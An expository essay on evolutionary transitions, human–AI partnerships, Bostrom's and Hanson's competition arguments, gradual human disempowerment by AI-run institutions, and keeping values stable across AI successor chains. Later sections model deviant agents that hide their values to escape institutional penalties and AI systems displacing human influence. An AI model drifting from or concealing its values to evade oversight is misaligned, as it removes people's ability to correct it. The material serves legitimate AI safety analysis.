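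Bourke sees no conflict among cells at the origin of multicellularity. The biologist Jacobus Boomsma thinks conflict played only a minimal role in the origin of any major transition. Bourke replies that the first bodies could form without conflict because earlier transitions had already brought other conflicts under control, including those involving selfish organelles and genes that copy themselves around the genome. He also thinks insect colonies were different from the start, because a colony is a family and not a clone. In some ants, bees and wasps, workers can still lay eggs that develop into males, but other workers stop them.

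Conflict appeared within bodies as they grew. Every cell division risks a mutation, and cancer starts when a cell ignores the signals to stop dividing and leaves more descendants inside the body than its neighbours do. Animals limit the danger by regulating cell division and setting the germ line apart early. Each new body also grows from a single cell, so its cells begin as clones, and a tumour in a parent's tissues normally dies with the parent.

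A few cancers outlive the animals in which they arose because their living cells pass from one animal to another. Biologists have found these transmissible cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several species of marine bivalve. The cell lineages accumulate mutations and evolve by natural selection over many generations. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* treats them as the clearest case in which something produced inside a lineage became a separate, antagonistic Darwinian population.

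The dog tumour is the closest biological parallel to the fear that something people make will become their rival. It began as part of a dog and shared nearly all of that dog's genes. Once it could spread to other dogs, its success no longer depended on whether the first dog had puppies, and its origin in a dog did not protect any dog from it.

A lineage that exploits its group can also become useful to it. Rainey describes microbial experiments in which mutant cells that exploited simple groups could, under the right conditions, start new groups, much as a germ line does. The outcome depended on whether the mutants reproduced through the group or in ways that harmed it.

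### Are people already becoming parts?

Szathmáry thinks human groups are too short-lived to have gone through the kind of transition that produced bee colonies. People move, marry outsiders and change allegiance. He still keeps human societies on his list of major transitions because language is a new system of inheritance and helps large numbers of unrelated people cooperate.

In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition*, Waring and Wood (2021) argue that culture is gradually replacing genes as the main system of human inheritance. Since much of culture belongs to groups, they conclude that the unit of selection is shifting from the genetic individual to the cultural group.

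A person can pass on an idea seconds after learning it, so culture may solve a problem before genes can respond, which weakens selection on the genes. Waring and Wood call this cultural pre-emption. They also point out that stone tools hardly changed for nearly 2 million years, probably because genes limited what early humans could learn, and then became more complex at an accelerating rate. They take this change as a sign that genes now constrain culture much less than they once did.

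Waring and Wood's medical examples show people depending on groups to reproduce. A Caesarean section saves mothers and babies who might otherwise die, and it slightly raises the chance that a daughter born this way will need one herself. Gestational surrogacy lets a couple have a genetic child whom neither could carry. Both require a body of medical knowledge that no individual could build alone. Waring and Wood also cite findings from Oceania that larger populations had more complex technology.

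In *Cultural inheritance is driving a transition in human evolution* (2025), Waring and Wood develop this into a theory in which the shift in inheritance drives the shift in individuality. They think the theory is testable. Nautilus reports in *Has culture overtaken genes in human evolution* that they propose a way to measure how fast the change is happening, though this is still only a proposal.

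The evidence for a change in inheritance is much stronger than the evidence for a new individual. A woman who has a Caesarean depends on a hospital, but unlike a liver cell, she still has a child of her own, and hospitals allow more people to reproduce. Rainey similarly objected in an earlier paper that societies, unlike beehives, do not produce offspring that resemble them. He compares one society replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain.

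Waring and Wood answer that cultural groups can compete without anyone dying, and that people can belong to several groups at once, so long as the groups affect who survives and reproduces. Their position is coherent, but it describes a much looser unit than a body or a hive. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *The economic superorganism in the complexity of evolution* gives a larger role to grain farming, which it compares with the fungus farming of ants and termites.

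### Three ways to combine humans and AI

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) considers a human beehive both horrifying and an "infinitely remote possibility". He thinks an egalitarian transition with AI could begin much more easily, because rules imposed from outside can subject a group to selection before the group can reproduce.

Rainey gives the example of microbes that form mats around the reeds in a pond. The spaces between reeds keep the mats apart. When one mat sinks, cells from another mat settle on the empty reed and start a new one. The mats now vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, although the cells have no adaptations for living in groups. He calls this ecological scaffolding. After enough selection, the groups may evolve their own ways of reproducing and no longer need the reeds.

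A laboratory experiment in the same paper shows how strong such selection can be. Researchers filled 60 wells with equal mixtures of two bacterial strains that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells, took two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new wells, and discarded the rest. When they chose at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they chose the wells closest to an equal mixture, both strains persisted. Selection on the groups counteracted selection on the cells, but only because the researchers kept applying it. Mathematical models predict that the strains would eventually come to depend on each other, but the experiment did not show this.

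In Rainey's human version, a law takes the place of the researchers. It would require everyone to have an AI device that learns from its owner, and parents to have its contents copied to a device for each child. Families would then pass on human and AI traits together, and human-AI pairs that worked well might leave more descendants. Nothing would have to be added to the human germ line. Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data.

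Frequent updates could prevent this. If a company replaced the software on every device each month, it would erase most of the differences that families had passed down, and selection works only if those differences persist. Rainey doubts that the inherited information could ever be free of outside influence. He worries that a state or a religious group might use it to steer people's behaviour towards its own goals.

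In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Michael Hochberg treat lasting AI systems as scaffolds. People would still be the ones who reproduce, but their reproductive success would depend increasingly on how well they fitted in with the technology. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* builds on this framework and distinguishes three routes by how reproduction works in each.

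The route closest to present conditions involves persistent AI that does not replicate in the Darwinian sense. Developers retrain and update a system that keeps its improvements, and people use it to communicate and make decisions. The system can alter human evolution by changing which people have children. It doesn't create a new Darwinian individual, because no combination of human and AI has offspring of its own. Even if institutions let people reproduce only when paired with a particular system, Rainey would regard that as a borderline case.

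Another route begins with AI lineages that copy themselves, vary and evolve. If humans became reliably attached to them and the two partners' reproduction became aligned, selection could act on the partnership, as it did on the early eukaryotic cell. This could produce a new individual, but it could also produce a parasite, because the partners would start with separate interests and would need some way to police or reject those that cheated.

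Rainey considers inherited AI the clearest candidate. In this scenario, AI becomes part of how a child develops, and a stable rule gives each child a version shaped by their parents' use. Human–AI pairs would then differ from one another, produce offspring pairs and pass on their shared traits, which is all Lewontin's conditions require.

Szathmáry has since co-written a warning about AI systems that evolve. *The evolution of AI* (2026), an Open Forum article on that work, argues that present trends in AI don't yet amount to a major transition but that a human–machine symbiosis would.

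Rainey warns that the founders of a composite need not end up in charge of it. Selection would favour whichever part coordinated the whole best, and people could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. They may not even remain essential, because a host can sometimes evolve to survive without its partner. Szathmáry reports that every known single-celled eukaryote without mitochondria descends from ancestors that had them.

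Companies may be a more immediate example than families. Rainey imagines a business that stores its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system. The owners copy the system to a new site and hire new people, and the new business inherits traits from the old one and can pass them on. Market competition would favour the businesses that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey expects these businesses to select, train and keep employees according to how well they comply with the system.

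What companies do to employees bears more directly on human values than anything that happened to mitochondria. A company can displace or change its employees' values without those employees having fewer children. An accountant who refuses to mislead customers might lose her job to someone willing to mislead them, which would displace her values. If the company instead trained her out of her scruples, her values would have changed.

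### From lost autonomy to lost values

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* states that in every known case the parts progressively lost autonomy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because biologists recognise these transitions partly by the parts' loss of independent reproduction, so partnerships whose members remained independent aren't counted. Not everything joins, either. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out that simpler forms go on living beside the more complex ones, and free-living bacteria are still abundant. The sample is also small. Multicellularity and plastids were each acquired more than once, but the eukaryotic cell, the case Rainey's warning relies on most, has only one known origin.

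The more serious difficulty is that cells and bacteria had no values to lose, so a cell whose descendants became sterile skin lost nothing it cared about. The biological record is evidence about reproduction and control, and control matters because people who lose it may be unable to protect what they value. But people can value many things besides control, and someone who lost her independence might still love her children, enjoy music and keep her promises.

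Shared reproductive interests also don't guarantee shared values. Identical twins are clones but can hold very different values, while adoptive parents and their children can share a whole way of life without having a recent common ancestor. The same caution applies to proposals for superorganisms made of copied uploads. If selection acted on human–AI pairs, it would favour whatever helped the pairs reproduce. This might include affection for children but not curiosity about mathematics, or the reverse if the AI did the childcare. We couldn't predict which human values would be favoured just from knowing that the partners' fates were aligned.

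In the bacterial experiment, 35 rounds took about ten weeks, whereas 35 human generations, at 25 years each, would take 875 years. Inherited AI could begin soon, as Rainey says, and still change people slowly through births and deaths. Companies and replicating AI systems don't have to wait for human generations, so they could displace people's values much sooner. Unlike cells, people can see a union coming and refuse it or set terms. Rainey worries that they may not recognise it, because AI first appears as an ordinary tool.

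Human groups are the only case on Szathmáry's list in which the parts certainly have the kind of values in question, and the evidence from them is mixed. Waring and Wood argue that cultural groups can spread even when this reduces their average member's reproductive success. In Tech Explorist's *Culture could be reshaping human evolution right now*, Wood cautions that cultural evolution "can produce both brilliant solutions and brutal consequences". Waring and Wood also list reduced aggression, docility and the tendency to internalise norms among the genetic changes that living with culture probably caused. If they are right, group life helped produce some of the dispositions behind human morality. Dependence on a larger whole can therefore create values as well as suppress them, though the docility that helps people live together also makes them easier to rule.

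## The argument that competition displaces human values

Bostrom's doubts about evolution rest on an argument about competition between two kinds of agent. Eudaemonic agents, as he calls them, are conscious and spend some of their time on things they enjoy for their own sake. Their rivals give up one or both of these when doing so makes them more productive. The argument has four premises:

1. In some future environments, agents that give up consciousness or enjoyment will be more productive than eudaemonic agents.
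2. Some agents of this kind will exist, and their copies or successors will share their dispositions.
3. More productive agents will use their gains to multiply, so their share of the population and its wealth will grow.
4. Nobody will be able to change which agents do best.

If all four are true, eudaemonic agents will eventually control almost none of the world's resources. Bostrom is agnostic about the first. The fourth would be false if there were a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level.

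### Bostrom's two scenarios

In the scenario Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, some people become uploads and copy themselves many times. Scientists then learn to isolate parts of a mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more. An upload might begin by renting an arithmetic module to do her accounts, then hire a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally leave decisions about her own life to a program that has scanned her goals. Uploads who prefer to do everything themselves produce less than their competitors and gradually lose ground. Eventually the economy may contain structures far more intricate than a human brain but no conscious beings.

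Bostrom objects to this world because it would have no inhabitants. He would not mind inhabitants that ran on silicon. Most people value a company only for what it does for people, and this economy would have companies but no people to benefit from them.

The scenario requires that minds can easily be split into modules that work independently. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module that fits it, in which case the most efficient unit could be about as complex as a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy their parts at will or send large amounts of data to other brains. The scenario also requires that efficient systems can work without consciousness. Nobody knows whether every system able to run a person's affairs would be conscious, but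 if so, outsourcing would move consciousness to other systems without ending it.

In his other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers remain conscious but lose humour, love, games, art, friendship, parenting and everything else that people enjoy for its own sake, because these things take time away from production. Bostrom imagines endless drudgery aimed at improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". People have a taste for play and friendship because it helped their ancestors leave descendants, and he asks why anyone should be confident that it will keep helping.

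Human dispositions suit an earlier environment and do not maximise reproduction in the present one, a mismatch Bostrom calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but few men do, because most people have no great desire for descendants as such. If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom would expect people eventually to evolve a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive dislike of contraception. A culture that favoured large families might spread even sooner.

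He gives the same explanation for modern prosperity. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population, which it has done for about two centuries because people want few children and children take years to grow up. An upload's copy is an adult as soon as it starts running, so an upload population could double within days. Settling space would not provide resources fast enough to keep up. Between its 100th and 200th years, a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would grow eightfold in volume, while a population doubling every ten years would grow about 1,000-fold. Unless something limits copying, income per copy falls until further copying is barely affordable, and any agent that spends money on enjoyment can afford fewer copies.

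The disequilibrium is therefore only temporarily reassuring. People can go on caring about things that no longer help them reproduce, but this is partly because human generations are long.

### How quickly a small advantage takes over

Bostrom gives no figures, but they are easy to work out. Suppose that eudaemonic agents make up 99 per cent of a population, and that their rivals make up 1 per cent and multiply 1 per cent faster per generation. There is then one rival for every 99 eudaemonic agents, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. The two groups are equal after n generations, where

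1.01ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.01 ≈ 462

After another 462 generations, the eudaemonic agents are down to 1 per cent. If the rivals multiply 10 per cent faster, the groups are equal after about 48 generations. How long this takes in years depends on how often agents reproduce:

| Length of a generation | Time to equality, rivals 1% faster | Time to equality, rivals 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years (humans) | Some 12,000 years | About 1,200 years |
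| 1 year | About 460 years | About 48 years |
| 1 day (agents copied daily) | About 15 months | About 7 weeks |

Making the rivals much rarer at the start delays them relatively little. If they begin as one agent in a million and have a 1 per cent advantage, they make up half the population after about 1,390 generations. That is only three times as long as if they had begun as one in a hundred, although they started 10,000 times rarer.

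It would be hard to protect eudaemonic agents by preventing rivals from arising. Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes could nearly eliminate copying mistakes, but an agent might also acquire a new disposition by learning, enhancing its abilities or combining modules in a new way. A society that banned all of these would stop developing. The original population would probably also include some rivals, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could.

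The table shows how fast the takeover would be if the premises were true, but it is not evidence for them. Nobody has measured the rivals' advantage or shown that they would have one. The calculation also assumes that the advantage stays constant. If rivals became less successful as they became more common, perhaps because eudaemonic agents were better at certain kinds of work, both could survive indefinitely. A tax that cancelled the 1 per cent advantage would also hold the shares steady.

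Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which rivals might outcompete eudaemonic agents. In one, the rivals take their resources until no eudaemonic agents are left. In the other, the eudaemonic agents survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller share of the population and own an ever smaller share of its wealth. Their numbers might even grow. If they grow by 1 per cent per generation and the rivals' numbers grow by slightly more than 2 per cent, there will be 99 times as many eudaemonic agents as at the start when the rivals catch up. Bostrom still considers the second outcome a disaster, because the rivals use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who cares mainly that good lives continue, and less about how many there are, might find it acceptable if it lasted.

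He doubts that a free market would make it last. Powerful rivals might steal from eudaemonic agents or lobby for laws that favour themselves. Some eudaemonic agents might change their preferences or have successors who don't share them, and enough rivals would have to change in the opposite direction to make up for this. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people might all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each would know that one contribution makes almost no difference and would spend the money on something else.

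Open conflict might protect some eudaemonic agents better. Bostrom points out that intelligent agents, unlike plants competing for light, can form alliances, and that advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently bound themselves to one. Eudaemonic agents who joined the winning side could then be safe forever, despite being less productive. This is an exception to the third premise, but it would require a destructive war.

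### Play and art as signals

Many people have hoped that competition will preserve play and art because they are useful. Disequilibrium can't fully explain why people dance, joke and write poetry, because their Stone Age ancestors also did things with no obvious practical use. One evolutionary explanation is that these displays are signals that are hard to fake. A weak peacock cannot grow a magnificent tail, so peahens can judge a mate's health by his tail. If future agents also need to prove their intelligence or wealth, they might go on making music.

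Bostrom gives three answers. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, agents could prove their qualities using fewer resources, just as banks already judge borrowers by their accounts rather than their watches. An auditor might one day inspect a mind directly and certify what it can do. Third, a costly signal may not be worth having. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, competed by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth, and young men sometimes prove their toughness through gang violence.

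The hope therefore depends on whether agents still need to judge qualities they can't see, whether display remains the most efficient way to judge them, and whether the display is something people value. Even if all three hold, the performer would also have to enjoy the music for its own sake, and a listener checking for intelligence might not require that. Hanson (1994) points out in *If Uploads Come First* that uploads might consciously control their facial expressions and so hide the signs that give human liars away. Uploads might well need new ways to establish trust as a result, but an employer who can run a thousand tests on copies of an applicant has little reason to rely on a display such as a poem.

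### What happens to wages and values when workers can copy themselves

Hanson, an economist, described how such a competition might begin. He assumed people would learn to upload brains before they could build human-level AI, so human minds would still do most of the valuable work. In one of his examples, an upload works as a contract lawyer. She would consider a copy's life worth living if it earned at least £6,000 a year after the cost of its computer, and lawyers currently earn £50,000. She can borrow money for the hardware, make a copy and let the copy repay the loan. She and her copies can repeat this until wages fall to about £6,000. Lawyers who want more have to leave the profession, and a large fraction of those who remain may be copies of her.

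A few people willing to do this would be enough, provided they didn't conspire to keep wages high. People already differ in how much hardship they will accept, so selection could begin without a new mutation. Lenders would speed up selection by looking for capable people with unusually low demands, who would be the most likely to repay. As Hanson put it, Darwinian evolution would catch up with a changing world and again become a powerful influence on human values.

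Hanson expected selection to favour whatever gave a lineage the best long-term financial return. Uploads who were reluctant to copy themselves would lose out, as would those who did so recklessly. Leisure would survive if it made workers more productive, but other "frills" would disappear. A copy might have to shut down when it ran out of money, so selection would favour those who saw this kind of death as no worse than forgetting a drunken party. Hanson thought the desire for children might be the hardest to change, even though raising a child would rarely be a good investment when adults could be copied.

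Hanson nevertheless found this future exciting. He argued that total wealth would rise, so people who did not upload could live comfortably on investments even as their wages fell. Each upload in a large family of copies would be poorer, but they would have chosen this, much as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. He thought most uploads would value their lives, even if hard or short. He also thought human values were varied enough to supply willing workers without anyone using drugs or torture to alter minds.

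If Hanson is right, the world he describes contains billions of conscious people who are glad to be alive, which is far better than Bostrom's economy without conscious beings. But their gladness is weaker evidence of good lives than it seems, because selection would have favoured people who accepted hard lives. The survivors would probably endorse their lives even if their ancestors would have found such lives unbearable. However, selection also shaped our own attachment to life, and few people consider that a reason to distrust it.

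The reply also requires that people who don't upload own enough of the new wealth and that courts enforce their claims. Above all, the workers must still have human minds. Hanson acknowledged that many of his conclusions might fail once people could build human-level AI at a competitive price or substantially redesign their brains. So far, AI has advanced rapidly, while nobody has uploaded a human. If AI systems multiply instead of uploaded humans, selection will start from whatever dispositions those systems have rather than those of the most willing human workers.

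Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition might also remove concern for one's own survival. He described superorganisms, which are groups of related uploads whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A superorganism could save a worker's state when she was rested and alert, start a copy whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy as soon as the task was done. Workers would then always be at peak performance, which might multiply output severalfold. A superorganism could also teach a million copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. But workers who wanted to go on living would try to escape.

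When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest gain in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for computers. A country could ban these practices, but Shulman thought an upload economy might double within weeks, so a country without a ban could soon dominate the rest. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. If a surprise attack would win a war but the retaliation would destroy 90 per cent of the attackers, ordinary citizens would face a 90 per cent chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies it could replace after rebuilding the hardware.

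Shulman doubted that volunteers would be hard to find. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. A soldier who would give her life once for her country might also do so many times if other copies could carry on her projects.

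Superorganisms would be very good at preventing value drift within a lineage, because they could replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state before its values changed. This would not stop another lineage from displacing them. Shulman also expected intense competition to push superorganisms to alter their own minds in risky ways, since a lineage that fell behind might lack the resources to exist.

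Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, made the argument more general. He suggested that humans occupy a narrow region in a large space of possible minds and that constraints keep them there. People have separate minds and can't rewrite their desires, copy the best workers, hand all their thinking to machines or build superintelligent AI. Each constraint that technology removes makes new kinds of mind possible, some of which may compete better without human values. He compared such minds to cave fish, which lose their eyes over generations because eyes use energy and are useless in the dark, and to laboratory RNA that lost nearly everything except what it needed to copy itself.

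Sotala considered this outcome inevitable unless someone controlled evolution, and doubted that anyone would succeed. But removing a constraint only makes new minds possible, and they can take over only if selection favours them. For example, he feared that people able to edit their desires would gradually make themselves permanently blissful and do little else. Such people would earn nothing and make few copies, so competition would work against them. That danger comes from temptation, and a world of Bostrom's tireless workers would be safe from it. Sotala adds a reason to expect more than two ways for values to disappear, since several constraints could weaken at once.

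### A race that ends

Competition could continue beyond Earth. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled a wave of colonists who settle around one star, build new "seeds" and launch them towards others. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, only lineages that maintain the highest sustainable average speed stay near the front. Selection therefore determines how colonists at the front behave, whatever the first settlers wanted. To travel slightly faster, they may use up almost everything they find, leaving little for anyone to live on.

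Shulman (2012) replied in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* that colonists who care about happiness can travel almost exactly as fast. He imagined a contest between Eudaimonians, who want to fill the galaxies with rich and happy lives, and Locusts, who want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can behave exactly like Locusts until there are no more galaxies to reach, and then use what they have to create happiness. Their probes need only an additional instruction to do this later. A probe would already carry an enormous amount of data and heavy equipment, so Shulman estimated that the instruction might slow it by one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be one hundredth of a light year behind when the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years.

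If the two populations' growth rates differed by only one part in a trillion per generation, the Locusts would need about 4.6 trillion generations to rise from 1 per cent to half. But the universe is expanding, and Shulman estimated that galaxies beyond a few billion light years are receding too fast for any probe to catch. Colonisation would therefore end before the Eudaimonians' tiny handicap could matter. The Eudaimonians would also have no reason to burn up the last galaxies they reached.

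Selection would be weaker still if colonists made long journeys, because fewer generations would pass before settlement ended. *Space races* contrasts a model of this kind, in which probes travel great distances, with Hanson's, in which colonists make short hops over many generations. Hanson (2008) argued that selection is strongest where nobody coordinates, so the mix of strategies among our descendants would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era.

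The patient strategy works if the race eventually ends and if the values take almost no resources to maintain, survive the wait unchanged, and belong to agents who can defend what they have won. An instruction in a probe's memory may meet these conditions if it has good error correction, though learning and redesign could still change how the probe interpreted it. An upload working for a subsistence wage is in a worse position. She might resolve to make time for friends and music once the competition was over, but economic competition has no natural end, whereas a race to colonize space ends when there are no galaxies left to claim. She could go on postponing friendship and music indefinitely, and would have neither in the meantime. In Bostrom's account, some eudaemonic agents survive only by permanently suppressing their inclinations.

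### When institutions no longer need people

Human values could also lose influence even if the agents who hold them neither die out nor fall behind in reproduction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. It defines a system's alignment as how far the system satisfies what humans want. People maintain some of this alignment explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Some is implicit and comes from the systems' need for human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit part may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

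The economy is the simplest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Shops sell coffee that people like because customers have money, and most customers have money because someone needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff or close human oversight will lose business to those that don't. Households will then have less to spend, and less of the economy will respond to what they want. This decline may begin before AI can do the work, since people won't train for jobs they expect to disappear.

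Kulveit and colleagues make a distinction similar to Bostrom's two senses of being outcompeted. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, perhaps through public payments or shares, but have little influence over an economy that increasingly serves other ends. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. Owning capital, as Hanson advises, may not be enough protection. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites the example of England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

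States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that mistreats its citizens too badly risks a smaller economy, a mutiny or a revolt, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to one that lives on oil revenue, which can give its citizens less attention. If its police and soldiers were also automated, the AI-funded state would not have to worry about them refusing orders. The comparison is better evidence that this could happen than that it will. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Governments court pensioners, who do comparatively little paid work, because they vote. Both examples show that explicit alignment, such as through voting, can survive when a state depends somewhat less on people, although in both cases most of the surrounding society still runs on human work.

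Kulveit and colleagues make a more Darwinian argument about culture. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and some spread by exploiting people's weaknesses. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers usually declined with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could remove this limit, and an ideology hostile to people might then spread without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could make an unrelated company's model behave similarly. Commercial developers now usually modify their products to prevent this, so people can still control such patterns when they have reason to.

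Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to restrain another may only move the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, people depend on the government instead of employers, but the government no longer depends on their taxes. Meanwhile, companies will use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

In Bostrom's scenarios, selection acts on individuals, and agents with human values leave relatively few copies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, competition acts on companies, states and ideas, and favours those that rely less on people. People could keep their numbers and their values but lose their influence, even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked. Ensuring that uploads or AI systems copy their values faithfully would not prevent this.

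A later paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), includes this idea as one route to catastrophe, but traces only the economic part, in which widespread use of AI displaces workers until people can't afford basic necessities. Protecting incomes might prevent that, but it wouldn't prevent relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have no power.

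Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* treats technology as driving history and people as passive. In his view, the paper includes feedback that worsens disempowerment but omits feedback that would slow it. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it. Belief alone can have large effects, as when customers wrongly expect a bank to fail and cause its failure by all withdrawing their money. He therefore suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology itself does.

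Jedlička is right that resistance makes a smooth decline less likely. But Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and they propose countermeasures, including taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI may decide and stronger democratic institutions. Conflict also wouldn't necessarily favour human values. Kulveit and colleagues expect rivalry between states, among other pressures, to drive governments towards AI, and frightened governments might adopt it faster.

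The disagreement is about whether resistance can spread widely enough that no one profits by ignoring it. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries accept that cost, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries where people have the least say.

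## Whether values could be held stable by control

A rule that individual companies or countries can evade gives little protection against competition. Some writers have considered much stronger forms of control, which might keep human values in place for a very long time. To work, such control would have to pass values on to successors intact and keep agents with other values from spreading faster than everyone else.

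### Copying values accurately

Copying errors are the easier problem. Suppose a computer stores three copies of a mind and regularly corrects any bit on which one copy disagrees with the other two. If each bit has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between checks, the majority will be wrong about three times in a million. With five copies, the error rate falls to about one in 100 million, and with seven, to about one in 29 billion. For uploads, Bostrom suggests checking each copy against the original several times before running it. He adds that engineers could encrypt the control systems of tiny self-copying machines, so that a random change would almost certainly destroy the machine instead of altering it. Biological parents could screen embryos for mutations, or avoid the reshuffling of genes by cloning themselves.

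None of this stops a perfect copy from changing later through learning or enhancement. Bostrom suggests a safety pact in which an upload, before altering herself, would give people she trusts, or a copy of herself, the power to reverse the change within a set period. The pact could catch a sudden change in her values, but it would miss one that appeared after the period ended.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered the same problem across generations of AI. People would choose the first system's values, and each system would build a successor that shared them. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson quotes Chalmers's ideal case, in which people could prove that a system would always have certain benign values and pass them on to every system it created.

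Without such a proof, even a small risk at each step adds up over a long chain of successors. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing the values, the chance that they survive n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which is 90 per cent after 100 steps, 37 per cent after 1,000 and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. If each system built its successor in a day, the chain would reach 1,000 steps in less than three years. For the values to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving that many steps, the risk at each step could be no more than about one in 100,000.

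Machines achieve far better reliability than this at simpler tasks. A computer running at a billion operations a second completes about 16 million billion of them in six months, and we usually trust the answer. But engineers can state exactly what each operation should produce, whereas nobody can yet state what it would take for a more capable mind to share its builder's values. Chalmers noted that a crisis might also force a system to build a powerful successor before it had time to get the values right. Greater intelligence might also change values by itself. Hume thought that reason could serve any set of values, while Kant thought that it required some and ruled out others. If Kant was right, a more rational successor might reject its builder's values as mistaken.

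Bostrom proposes a way to make a chain safer as it grows longer. He imagines a civilisation that sends out space probes with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to give their descendants the same desire. As technology improved, the laws would require stricter checks on each new generation, so the risk of defection would approach zero. Whether the chain could last forever would depend on how fast the risk fell. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves at every step, the chain has a 99.8 per cent chance of lasting forever, because the risks add up to only 0.2 per cent. If the risk instead falls to a half of its first value at the second step, a third at the third, a quarter at the fourth and so on, the risks have no finite total and the chain will eventually break, though probably not for an extremely long time.

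### Putting deviants at a disadvantage

In a single chain, one failure is permanent. A population can recover, because lineages that keep the original values can grow to replace those that lose them. Call agents who have lost the values deviants, without implying that they are wrong. Suppose that a fraction μ of the other agents become deviants in each generation, and that institutions make deviants multiply more slowly by a fraction s. If q is the deviants' share of the population, new deviants add about μ(1 − q) to it in each generation, and selection removes about sq(1 − q). The two balance when

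q = μ/s

If μ is 0.001 and s is 0.05, the share settles at 2 per cent. Population geneticists use the same formula for harmful mutations that keep arising in organisms with one copy of each gene. With μ fixed at 0.001, the result depends on s as follows:

| Disadvantage imposed on deviants | Deviants' share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.1% or less | 100% |

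With the same error rate but without selection, 63 per cent of lineages would have lost the values after 1,000 generations. In terms of the Price equation, when there is selection, it moves the average back towards the original values by the same amount that faulty transmission moves it away.

The last row of the table shows that deviants can take over even with a slight disadvantage, if they arise faster than the institutions can suppress them. With a 5 per cent advantage instead, they become the majority after about 80 generations, even if there were none at the start.

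The formula applies only if the institutions can recognise deviants. Suppose that one in every hundred new deviants can hide its values completely and escape the penalty. Hidden deviants then accumulate at one in 100,000 per generation, reaching 1 per cent of the population after 1,000 generations and half of it after about 69,000. That is slow, but the penalty also favours deviants who hide better, so the real rate could rise. The officials who set the penalty are also members of the population. If enough of them are deviants, s will fall, the deviants' share will grow, and they will obtain more offices.

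### Bostrom's tax on competitors

The formula helps explain why Bostrom prefers making deviants less successful, which raises s, to preventing them from arising, which lowers μ. Halving μ reduces the deviants' share by as much as doubling s, but only while s is larger than μ. Once deviants have an advantage, lowering μ only delays them. Bostrom therefore rejects prevention as a strategy on its own, though he thinks it could help in particular cases, such as a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

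His main proposal is to change the fitness function, the relationship between an agent's traits and the number of copies or descendants it leaves. He rejects the complaint that this would help the weak and unfit at the expense of the strong. Strength in this sense is only the ability to multiply by the means available, so laws and customs already help determine which agents are strong.

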